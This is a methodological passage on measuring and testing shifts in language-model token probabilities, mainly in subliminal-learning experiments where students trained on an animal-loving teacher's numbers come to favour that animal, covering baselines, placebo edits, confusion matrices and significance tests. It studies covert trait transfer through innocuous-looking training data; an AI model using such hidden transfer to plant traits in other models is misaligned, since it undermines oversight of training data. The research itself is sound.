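A result should include the two absolute probabilities, the raw fold increase, the adjusted fold increase and an interval computed on the log scale. The absolute probabilities show whether the word is still rare and how close its probability is to 1. Comparing the two fold increases shows how much of the rise the target shares with the controls. If the fold increases are geometric means over prompts, the probabilities should be geometric means too, or their ratio will not match the raw fold increase. Arithmetic means are worth adding to any discussion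 of how often the model will name an owl.

To get the interval, the researcher computes the adjusted log fold for each prompt, takes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $s$ over $n$ independent prompts, and calculates

$$\bar d \pm t^{*}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t^{*}$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Exponentiating the two ends turns them into folds. Suppose 16 prompts give a mean of 0.69 nats with a standard deviation of 0.60. The standard error is 0.15 and $t^{*}$ is 2.13, so the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.01 nats, or from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. It extends further above 2 than below it, as an interval for a ratio should.

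Applying the same formula to the folds themselves can give an interval that includes negative values, which are impossible for a fold. For three prompts with folds of 0.5, 1 and 8, the interval runs from −7 to 14.

When the log folds are strongly skewed, a bootstrap avoids assuming a normal distribution. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) resamples its prompts 2,000 times with replacement and recalculates its result each time. That result is the mean gain in the target's log-probability over an alternative answer, divided by the mean gain from a reference intervention. Each resample uses the same prompts for both means, so each prompt's readings stay paired. The same procedure works for a fold increase if each draw includes a prompt's readings from both models.

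For the example at the start of this section, with these 16 prompts, the entry would list geometric mean probabilities for "owl" of 0.20% in the baseline model and 1.00% in the treated model. It would also give a raw fold increase of 5.0 and an adjusted fold increase of 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 over prompts. The entry needs the words "over prompts" because the interval does not measure how much the result would change if the researcher fine-tuned the model again. A separate test is needed to determine whether a twofold increase is large enough to count as a shift and whether it exceeds the variation between training runs.

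## Choosing what to compare against

A fold increase divides the fine-tuned model's probability by the baseline model's, so the choice of baseline determines what the result measures. Suppose "owl" becomes five times as probable after fine-tuning on numbers from an owl-loving teacher. Some of that rise could come from training on numbers of any kind, and some from training on the output of a teacher that loves something, whatever it is. Control tokens remove changes shared by all animal names, but if fine-tuning this model on any numbers favours "owl" over "lion", measuring that effect requires another model for comparison.

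The table lists the usual comparisons, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What it has in common with the treated model | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | The original weights | Preferences the model already had |
| Sham baseline | The same kind of intervention, without the concept | Drift caused by the intervention itself |
| Placebo edit | The same amount of changed text | Sensitivity to any change of wording |
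| Models treated for other concepts | Everything except which concept the intervention promotes | Effects of promoting any concept |

The placebo edit matters most when the intervention is text, such as a system prompt. When the intervention is fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model and its baseline receive the same prompt, so there is no difference in wording to account for.

### The untouched model

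The untouched model takes no work to make, and comparing against it subtracts any preference the model had from the start. The result is the total change, which is the right figure for measuring how the new model differs from the old one, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

Even this baseline needs care when the researcher changes more than one thing. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, measured how far students moved towards the teacher's animal compared with the parent, which is the model before any training. In one experiment they added random noise to the parent's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise alone could have changed the model's favourite animals, so they compared the noisy students with the noisy parent. With noise, the shift was 1.9 times as large as without it in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large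 in Llama 3.1 8B.

That comparison removes the direct effect of the noise, but a noisy model might also drift further under any fine-tuning. To test this, a researcher could train a noisy student on numbers the noisy parent generated with no animal involved. Hadley and Gultepe generated such control numbers from the unbiased parent, but their main measure of preference is the change from the parent.

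### The sham baseline

Blank and colleagues trained a sham baseline of this kind, a clean student trained on numbers its teacher wrote under a neutral system prompt. They scored it on internal activations instead of token probabilities. For each trait, they defined the teacher's direction as the average difference between the original model's activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral prompt. At intervals over the first 1,000 training steps, they computed the cosine between this direction and the shift that fine-tuning had caused in the student's activations. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

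The cosine rose steadily in students whose teachers had a trait preference, but stayed at about 0.1 in the clean student, whose teacher had none. Training on numbers therefore moved the model slightly along the trait directions even without a trait, and most of the alignment in the other students came from their teachers' preferences.

The same control works for log-probabilities. If $P_0$, $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities of "owl" in the untouched, sham and treated models, then

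$$\frac{P_T}{P_0} = \frac{P_S}{P_0} \times \frac{P_T}{P_S}.$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.2%, 0.5% and 1.0%. Training on numbers accounts for a 2.5-fold increase and the owl-loving teacher for a further twofold increase, which makes a fivefold increase in total. Reporting all three probabilities lets a reader see both parts. The adjusted fold increase splits the same way.

Comparing against a sham can also reverse a conclusion. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* compares each student of a trait-loving teacher with a sham student. In Qwen2.5-7B, the students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs and tigers named those animals less often than the sham student did. If training on any numbers makes a model say "elephant" more often, the student of an elephant-loving teacher could seem to have picked up the preference when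 compared with the original model, but not when compared with the sham student.

The sham should match the treated model in everything but the concept: the number of examples, the filter, the training settings, the number of runs and, though it is easy to overlook, the teacher's prompt. Cloud and colleagues gave their control teacher no system prompt, while Blank and colleagues gave theirs a neutral one. The neutral prompt is the closer match because the owl-loving teacher also had a system prompt. If the prompt is left out, the chat template may also insert its default one.

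Repeated runs should also include new data. In the reproduction, all five fine-tuning runs for a trait used the same 10,000 examples. Those runs show how much results vary with the randomness of training, but any quirk of the dataset affects all five. Generating two or three sham datasets would show how much such quirks affect the results.

For steering, the natural control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Adding a large vector in any direction can disrupt a model's answers, and the random vector shows how much of the change in the log-probability of "owl" is due to disruption. Blank and colleagues used random vectors and vectors for other traits as baselines when they tested whether a student model had learned its teacher's steering vector.

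### The placebo edit

When the intervention is a system prompt, the treated model receives different text from the baseline, and language models respond to wording changes that should not matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, examine this problem in tests where one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, is changed and any change in the output is attributed to that detail. They call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes the wording as well as the patient's gender. As a placebo, they use a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens.

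One study compared the effect of swapping the patient's gender with the effect of paraphrasing the question. It first used 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out those where gender affects the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that was not significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first figure would have suggested that gender influences about one diagnosis in seven. In a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference. The larger model probably does respond to gender, but the effect is closer to 1.4 percentage points than 7.4.

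Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that an earlier study had used to argue that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Combining the four edits with three questions, five measures and two Llama models gave 120 tests. Only 5 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

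The choice of placebo strongly affected the outcome. Yang and colleagues also tried adding one irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Against this placebo, uncertain and colourful language appeared to have much larger effects. But those edits rewrite much of the text, and models change more answers when more tokens change. On the question of whether a patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

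Repeating the unchanged prompt was an even weaker baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edited prompt's result differed from the unchanged prompt's by more than random sampling would explain, but in 12 of those 14 it did not differ significantly from the paraphrase's. A researcher who measures only sampling noise, or only the numerical noise in log-probabilities, will therefore use too low a threshold for concluding that a prompt intervention had an effect.

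These null results are limited because a set of 100 descriptions can miss small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the medical meaning makes the baseline too demanding. Extensive rewrites were also poorly matched. When the edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little. This would exaggerate the effect of colourful language, the only edit with significant results. Yang and colleagues doubt that poor matching explains those results, because half of the paraphrases for that edit reached at least 97% of their target.

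The method does detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. They also found a gender bias in two Qwen3 models, which they asked to choose between "professor" and "nurse" for 4,472 biographies of people in those professions, taken from the Bias-in-Bios collection. They measured the "professor" logit minus the "nurse" logit. Changing a biography from male to female lowered this difference by about 0.5 nats, which multiplies the odds of "professor" by 0.6. In the larger model, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because most of the original differences were far too large for half a nat to reverse. Counting changed answers alone could easily have made the bias look negligible.

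Yang and colleagues changed male biographies to female ($d_i = +1$) and female ones to male ($d_i = -1$). Their estimate is the average of $d_i\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the edited biography's logit difference minus the paraphrase's. With equally many edits in each direction, a disturbance that always favours "professor" enters the average with opposite signs for the two directions and cancels. A preference study can do the same by comparing an owl-loving system prompt with a lion-loving one.

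### Pairing the readings

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues calculate how much the edit and the placebo each change the output, then subtract the placebo's change from the edit's. They test whether the average difference across prompts is above zero. Some prompts are sensitive to almost any edit, and subtracting within a prompt removes much of the variation this causes.

The invented example below applies this to a preference study. Each entry is the change in log P(owl) − log P(lion), in nats, from the baseline with no system prompt. The placebo is a system prompt of similar length and form that mentions no animal.

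| Neutral prompt | Owl-loving system prompt | Placebo system prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without the placebo for comparison, the owl prompt appears to raise "owl" 3.7-fold (1.3 nats) relative to "lion". The placebo accounts for 0.5 nats of this, which leaves a 2.2-fold increase (0.8 nats). If the researcher treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of the 0.8-nat difference would be 0.55 nats, too large to conclude much. The paired differences vary far less, so the standard error of their mean is 0.13 nats.

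A placebo is essential when the measure can't be negative, as with the share of changed answers or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Yang and colleagues use to measure how far two probability distributions differ. Any noise makes such measures positive. If paraphrasing shifts the gap between "owl" and "lion" at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the shifts average zero, but their average size is 0.24 nats. A log fold increase can be positive or negative, so random effects of wording tend to cancel over many prompts, but consistent effects remain, such as the 0.5 nats in the table.

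### Picked numbers and broad shifts

A sound baseline can't correct for a researcher who tries many interventions and reports the most successful one. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example. It proposes that subliminal learning works through entangled tokens, which are pairs such as "owl" and "087" whose probabilities rise together. To find these pairs, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved an animal, asked for its favourite, and picked the number tokens that this prompt favoured most. They then told the model that it loved one of those numbers and asked for its favourite animal. The system prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

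This is a 90-fold increase, produced by a prompt that doesn't mention an animal, and the procedure worked for 12 of 18 animals. However, the comparison is with the model before it received the number prompt, so the result does not show whether 23 has a special connection with cats or whether "You love the number 57" would have worked nearly as well.

A later analysis gives a reason for doubt. It used logit changes that Zur and colleagues had published for ten animals, each measuring how much a number token's logit changed when the prompt said the model loves a given animal. The changes depended mostly on the animal and little on the number. For the peacock, the logits of number tokens generally rose by about 9, while for the octopus even the most favoured number's logit fell by 0.06. The numbers picked for each animal were the upper tail of that animal's cluster of values. An equal rise in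 all the number logits doesn't make any number more probable relative to the others, so the top few could be mostly noise.

The same analysis tracked 50 of the picked pairs through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The loving prompt's effect on the animal's logit grew from layer to layer, while its effect on the number's logit barely changed. This was a brief exploratory study of one small model, and it examined only how animals affect numbers. It weakens the explanation for the 90-fold increase but doesn't show that other numbers would produce the same increase.

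When many prompts are tried, the largest change can be big by chance. Suppose 1,000 number prompts change the log-probability of an animal by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The largest increase will be about 0.97 nats, which multiplies the probability by 2.6. With a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, the largest increase will be almost tenfold. For each animal, Chauhan and Shah reported the highest ratio among the numbers they tried, so a ratio above 1 for 52 of 56 animals is weaker evidence than it seems.

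Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.2 1B suggests that a ratio to an empty prompt also mixes the effect of the number with that of the sentence around it. The highest ratio exceeded 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned version but for only 1 of 20 in the base version. For the other 19, no number they tried made the animal more probable than it was after an empty prompt. The sentence "you love *n*" apparently makes most animals less likely in the base model whatever the number. Chauhan and Shah propose "the number is *n*" as a control, which keeps the number but doesn't mention love.

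A researcher can separate entanglement from a broad shift by comparing the picked number with randomly chosen ones in the same sentence. For example, they could fix a list of 100 random numbers in advance, put each into "You love the number *n*", and record the log-probability of "cat" relative to other animals. They should use new questions about favourites that weren't used to pick 23. If 23 and "cat" are entangled, 23 should still raise "cat" much more than the random numbers do, whereas if the shift is broad, 23 should fall somewhere in the middle of them. Commenters on the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* asked for similar comparisons, including whether "owl" is linked more closely to "087" than to other numbers.

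*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) comes close to this test by using all 1,110 of Llama 3.1's tokens for numbers of up to three digits, rather than a selected subset. For each of 18 animals, Velmurugan correlated two log-probabilities across these numbers, that of the number when the prompt says the model loves the animal and that of the animal when the prompt says the model loves the number. A shift that affects every number equally can't contribute to this correlation. The correlation averaged 0.109 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.085 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

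So the number does seem to matter, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Even that could be partly due to numbers that are common after any prompt and raise every animal's log-probability. Velmurugan controlled for this in a related test, which predicts an animal's log-probability from the similarity between the model's output vectors for the animal and the number. Subtracting the average correlation obtained with the other 17 animals' vectors reduced the correlation from 0.188 to 0.155 in the smaller model and from 0.108 to 0.046 in the larger one. Some of the association is therefore specific to the animal, especially in the smaller model. These averages don't rule out a few strongly linked pairs, which may include 23 and "cat".

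Other evidence suggests that such pairs are not the main cause of subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found that rearranging the numbers in the training data greatly reduced transfer, even though the numbers stayed the same. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that transfer depends on a small set of divergence tokens and does not need general token entanglement. Divergence tokens occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens, so identifying them requires comparing such teachers.

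### Models treated for other concepts

The owl-lover's student learned from a teacher told to love owls, while the sham student's teacher had no instruction to love anything. An emotional prompt may change the numbers a teacher writes in ways unrelated to its favourite animal. Students of lion-loving and fox-loving teachers control for this, because their teachers were also told to love an animal. If the probability of "owl" rises as much in these students as in the owl-lover's student, the rise has little to do with the teacher's love of owls.

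Zur and colleagues made this kind of comparison on training data. They calculated how often each animal's picked numbers appeared in the dataset from the teacher that loved that animal, relative to the other animals' datasets. For most animals, but not the elephant, the picked numbers were more common in the matching dataset. This is better evidence of a specific link than the rise in "cat", because a broad shift towards numbers would not produce the match. However, it only covers the effect of animals on numbers.

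A design from 2026 extends the comparison to student models. For each trait on a list, the researcher trains a student on data from a teacher with that trait. Every student is then scored on every trait, which gives a confusion matrix with a row for each student and a column for each trait. The researcher subtracts the untrained model's score on each trait from every entry in that trait's column. The invented example below shows the resulting changes in log-probability, in nats.

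| Student of a teacher that loves | "owl" | "lion" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| owls | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| lions | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| foxes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The design describes the score of student $i$ on trait $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,\delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general level. The row term $r_i$ is high if a student gains more than the others even on traits its teacher did not have. For example, the owl-lover's student gained 0.9 nats on "lion", compared with 0.6 for the fox-lover's student, and 0.4 on "fox", compared with 0.1 for the lion-lover's student. The column term $c_j$ is high if a trait rises in every student, as "owl" does. The indicator $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 on the diagonal, where student and trait match, and 0 elsewhere, so $\gamma$ is the extra rise that comes from the match. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is noise.

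The log-probability of "owl" rose by 2.3 nats in the owl-lover's student compared with the untouched model, a tenfold increase in probability. But it also rose by 0.8 nats in each of the other two students, and the owl-lover's student's log-probabilities for lions and foxes rose as well. The fitted $\gamma$ is 1.2 nats, a 3.3-fold increase in probability. In a complete matrix, the least-squares estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other entries, here 1.8 − 0.6.

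Zhao and Zhong's method of subtracting row and column means gives a slightly different result, because the means include the diagonal entry. With $N$ traits, the method shrinks a uniform diagonal effect by a factor of $1 - 1/N$. This hardly matters for their 30 colours, but with three animals it would reduce an effect of 1.2 nats to 0.8.

The first reported estimates of $\gamma$ come from experiments on 410-million-parameter Pythia models, using three traits related to business, politics and entertainment. A steering vector gave each teacher its trait. The training data consisted of pairs of ordinary answers rather than numbers written by the teachers, and the students were trained to prefer the answer in each pair that the steering had made more likely. Scoring the students' text with a classifier gave a $\gamma$ of 0.149 (95% interval 0.061 to 0.238), and measuring the trait's strength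 in their activations gave 0.284 (0.028 to 0.540). Both estimates are positive, so the students tended to acquire their own teacher's trait.

The text interval is narrower than the activation interval and probably overstates the certainty. The activation interval is about as wide as expected from a fit to nine numbers, one per cell. The text interval's width suggests a fit that treated hundreds of scores as independent, but they came from only three trained students. Scoring more text from the same students reduces the noise in each cell, but it doesn't show how much the results would change if the researcher trained the students again.

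An average diagonal effect can also hide large differences between teacher-student pairs. In a second experiment, the rows and columns were five copies of the same model with different random starting weights, and all the teachers had the entertainment trait. The diagonal therefore tested whether transfer works best when teacher and student have the same starting weights. Transfer was strong only among two of the five copies, and matching pairs had no consistent advantage. The average $\gamma$ peaked after 4,000 training steps and then declined. A report should print the whole matrix along with $\gamma$.

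The design also reduces the temptation to report only the animals that worked. Before training any students, the researcher gives the model each trait directly and drops those that don't change its behaviour. This selection is legitimate because it doesn't use the students' results. Every trait that passes stays in the matrix, even if it fails to transfer. The traits should also be reasonably distinct. If an owl-lover's student assigns more probability to "hawk" and a hawk-lover's student assigns more to "owl", those entries raise the off-diagonal average and make $\gamma$ too small.

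The number of cells grows with the square of the number of traits, but the researcher can leave some out as long as the diagonal stays complete and enough other cells remain to estimate the row and column terms. This saves much less computation with token log-probabilities than when every cell needs many written answers, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all the animals and most of the computation goes into training one student per row.

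The smallest version has two students, one from an owl-loving teacher and one from a lion-loving teacher. If $G$ is log P(owl) − log P(lion) in each student, then

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{owl student}} - G_{\text{lion student}}\right).$$

This is the half-difference that *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses to cancel whatever the two students share. A positive $\gamma$ could still come entirely from the lion-lover's student. Comparing both students with a sham student shows which one's $G$ changed. If $G$ is 1.5 in the owl-lover's student, −0.5 in the lion-lover's and −0.4 in the sham, nearly all of the difference comes from the owl-lover's student.

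## Deciding whether a shift is significant

An adjusted fold increase of 2 could mean that training on numbers written by an owl-lover makes a model favour owls. It could also come from a lucky choice of prompts or controls, or from chance variation in one training run. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a rise at least that large, and that estimate depends on whether the researcher treats the prompts, the controls or the training run as random.

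### Four sources of variation

Numerical noise is usually the smallest source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the variation in the top token's probability when four open models answer the same questions at different batch sizes. The average standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16 and below 0.1 in FP16. Repeating a forward pass averages this noise out but adds no evidence about other prompts.

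The shift varies more between prompts. The same intervention can raise the probability of "owl" threefold after one question and not at all after another. The choice of controls also affects the result. In the earlier example with "lion", "fox" and "cat", the adjusted fold increase was 2.0, but it is 1.8 without "lion" and 2.2 without "cat".

A second student trained in the same way but with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, would differ from the first. Testing one fine-tuned model on many prompts doesn't measure this variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured variation from prompts and from seeds in readings of models' internal activations. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by 1% to 3%, while retraining with another seed changed some of them by about 20% of the full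 effect, so error bars that covered only the prompts would have been far too short.

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ pairs of a treated and a sham model, and uses $S$ stems, $m$ paraphrases of each and $r$ readings of each paraphrase. The variance of the mean adjusted log fold is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{stem}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{para}}^2}{Sm} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{num}}^2}{RSmr}.$$

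If the standard deviation is 0.3 nats between runs, 0.5 between stems, 0.3 between paraphrases and 0.05 from numerical noise, then one pair of models and 16 stems with one wording each give a standard error of 0.33 nats. Reading every prompt ten times leaves it at 0.33, and using ten times as many stems reduces it only to 0.30. Adding three more pairs of models, with the original 16 stems, reduces it to 0.21.

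The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| This student favours "owl" after questions of this kind | Stem |
| "Owl" rose more than animal words generally do in this student | Word |
| Training on an owl-lover's numbers makes students favour "owl" | Training run |

### Pairing the readings by prompt

For the first claim, the researcher computes the adjusted log fold for each prompt, averages it over the paraphrases of each stem, and tests whether these averages tend to be above zero. Suppose the averages for eight stems are 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 nats.

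The sign test uses only the direction of each stem's shift. Seven of the eight shifts were upward. If all 256 possible patterns of rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of seven or more rises would be 9/256, or about 0.035.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the changes. It ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the falls. The one fall, −0.2, has rank 2. Only 3 of the 256 possible patterns of rises and falls give a total of 2 or less.

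The paired t-test uses the values themselves. The mean is 0.525 nats and its standard error is 0.160, so $t$ is 3.28 with 7 degrees of freedom.

| Test | One-sided p-value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.035 | Rises and falls are equally likely without an effect |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.012 | Changes are symmetric around zero without an effect |
| Paired t | 0.007 | The mean change is roughly normally distributed |

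The t-test is a reasonable default for log changes, which are continuous and often roughly bell-shaped. If one stem has a change of 9 nats and the rest are near zero, the sign test is safer. The p-values above are one-sided, which is appropriate only if the researcher decided beforehand that a fall would not count as a finding. Otherwise, the researcher should double them.

A fourth option is the sign-flip permutation test, which recalculates the mean for every pattern of signs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that runs the test exactly for up to 12 units and by random sampling for more. In the example, the test gives a p-value of 3/256, the same as the Wilcoxon test.

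Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, applied the paired t-test to subliminal learning. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, a system prompt to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They fine-tuned students on the paraphrases and asked them 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times each. For each question, they compared the share of answers naming the target animal with the share from a control student, whose teacher had no system prompt. When the target was dolphins, the student named them 19.1 percentage points more often than the control (p < 0.001). The 2.1-point gain for wolves was also significant (p = 0.026), but the 3.6-point gain for owls was not (p = 0.131) because it varied more from question to question. All these p-values treat the questions as the sample, so they don't show whether a newly trained student would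 have gained as much. Many of the questions may also be close to paraphrases of each other. For example, one asks for a favourite animal in a single word, and another asks which animal speaks to the model's soul.

### Why paraphrases are not separate evidence

If the log-probability of "owl" rises on all ten of ten independent prompts, the sign test gives p = $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001. If those prompts are paraphrases of two stems, they count as only two independent observations, and the correct p-value is $1/2^2$, or 0.25.

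Early work on log-probabilities often ignored similarity between templates. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) used Kurita and colleagues' log probability bias score to study gender bias in models of medical text. They applied the Wilcoxon test to between 256 and 18,000 template sentences per topic, many of which differ only in details such as a patient's age or an abbreviation. In SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, the scores for men and women differed by 0.13 across 18,000 heart disease templates and by 0.83 across 480 painkiller templates. Only the smaller difference was significant. The number of templates probably explains part of this, because near-copies tend to lower a test's p-value without adding much information.

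In 2024, Miller noted that error bars were still conspicuously absent from most question-and-answer tests of language models, and recommended clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. Applied to log folds $d_{ic}$, where $i$ is a prompt and $c$ its stem, the formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within one stem before squaring. If paraphrases deviate in the same direction, the sum is large. If their deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

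Survey statisticians summarize the loss with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per stem and $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts from the same stem. With six paraphrases per stem and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so 180 prompts give about as much precision as 51 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether this formula predicts precision in advance. The data included grade-school maths problems generated from templates, where $\rho$ was 0.74. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 with 100 problems from 10 templates. The textbook formula underpredicted this increase by 13% to 21% because it didn't account for the 100-template draws using a large share of the available templates. A version that corrected for this was accurate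 to within a few percent. Going from 5 to 10 problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

For a set of 60 prompts, 20 stems with three paraphrases each are therefore better than 10 stems with six. The standard error is 0.12 nats for the first design and 0.16 for the second, using the standard deviations assumed earlier and ignoring variation between runs. A few paraphrases per stem are still useful because they show whether a result depends on the exact wording.

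For independent stems, Miller's planning formula gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true log fold of $\delta$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$S \approx \frac{7.85\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log folds between stems. Miller's full version also has terms for sampling noise, which are zero for next-token probabilities. If $s$ is 0.6, detecting a 1.5-fold increase takes about 18 stems, and detecting a 1.2-fold increase takes about 85.

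### Small samples

Error bars based on the normal distribution are too narrow when the sample is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this using simulated test scores with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were intervals from the clustered formula and from paired differences when there were few questions.

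The simulations used right-or-wrong scores, and the normal formula clearly fails on these when every score is the same. If a model names an owl in 0 of 20 answers, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian methods, runs from 0% to 16%. Log-probabilities don't have this problem, but their intervals still require the t distribution, whose critical value for five stems is 2.78 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96.

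The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole stems with replacement, works well with a few dozen stems and badly with a handful. With five stems, its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{4/5}$, and its percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values, so its interval is about 63% as wide as the t interval. In Qiu's study, nominal 95% intervals from this method covered the truth 85% of the time with ten templates. On a coding benchmark whose tasks come from different software repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. With only one group, every resample contains the same group, so the method can't detect variation between groups.

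Qiu obtained better coverage by taking $\rho$ from earlier evaluations and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For example, suppose a preference study has four stems with ten paraphrases each, and the 40 log folds have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats. The ordinary standard error is 0.09. If earlier measurements gave a $\rho$ of 0.74, the factor is 2.8 and the corrected standard error is 0.26. Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from at least 15 sources, and cautions that $\rho$ depends on the model and the benchmark.

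With $S$ stems, the smallest one-sided p-value from an exact sign, Wilcoxon or sign-flip test is $1/2^S$. For four stems that is 0.0625, so a study needs at least five to reach 0.05. With exactly five, the preference for the concept must rise on every stem.

### Ranking the target among the controls

The second claim, that "owl" rose more than animal words generally do, calls for a rank test. The researcher averages each word's change in log-probability over the stems and compares the target with $K$ controls:

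$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that rose at least as much as the target}}{K + 1}.$$

If the intervention affects "owl" no differently from the $K$ controls, the change for "owl" is equally likely to have any of the $K+1$ ranks. It ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With six controls, the p-value can't be lower than about 0.14, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

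The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if there is no effect specific to "owl", swapping it with any control leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. The words can rise and fall together, but they must all have the same tendency to move. A rare target among common controls violates this assumption. In the earlier example, flattening the distribution raised a word at 0.01% by 1.4 nats relative to a word at 10%, so the rare word would rank first every time, with no change in preference. Matching controls to the target by baseline probability and length makes exchangeability more plausible. Running the same test on sham students checks the assumption, since "owl" should rank above all 19 controls in about one sham student in 20.

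Unlike the tests on stems, the rank test accounts for random drift during training, even if the researcher has trained only one student. Drift moves the controls as well as the target, so the spread of the controls indicates how far a word can move by accident. However, the test doesn't show whether the target would also rise in another student.

### Several training runs

To test a claim about the training procedure, the researcher gives each run a single score, which is the target's log-probability minus the controls' average log-probability, averaged over stems. A permutation test then compares the scores of the treated runs with those of the sham runs. If every treated run scores higher than every sham run, the one-sided p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to split the runs into groups of the same sizes.

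| Treated and sham runs | Possible splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 + 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 + 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 + 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 + 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

Three runs of each kind are therefore the minimum for this test. A two-sample t-test can give smaller p-values, but with three runs per group it relies heavily on the assumption that results are normally distributed across runs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* plots each of its five runs next to the mean and a 95% interval across seeds, so readers can see whether one run dominates. Those runs shared one dataset, so supporting a claim about owl-loving teachers in general would also require generating new numbers for each run.

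### Testing several concepts

A researcher who tests 18 animals at the 5% level has a 60% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and no preference was transferred. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0028. For a rank test with $K$ controls, $1/(K+1)$ must be no larger than $0.05/18$, so $K$ must be at least 359. Finding that many animals comparable to "owl" would be hard. Alternatively, six treated runs per animal and six sham runs would be enough, and all 18 animals can share the sham runs.

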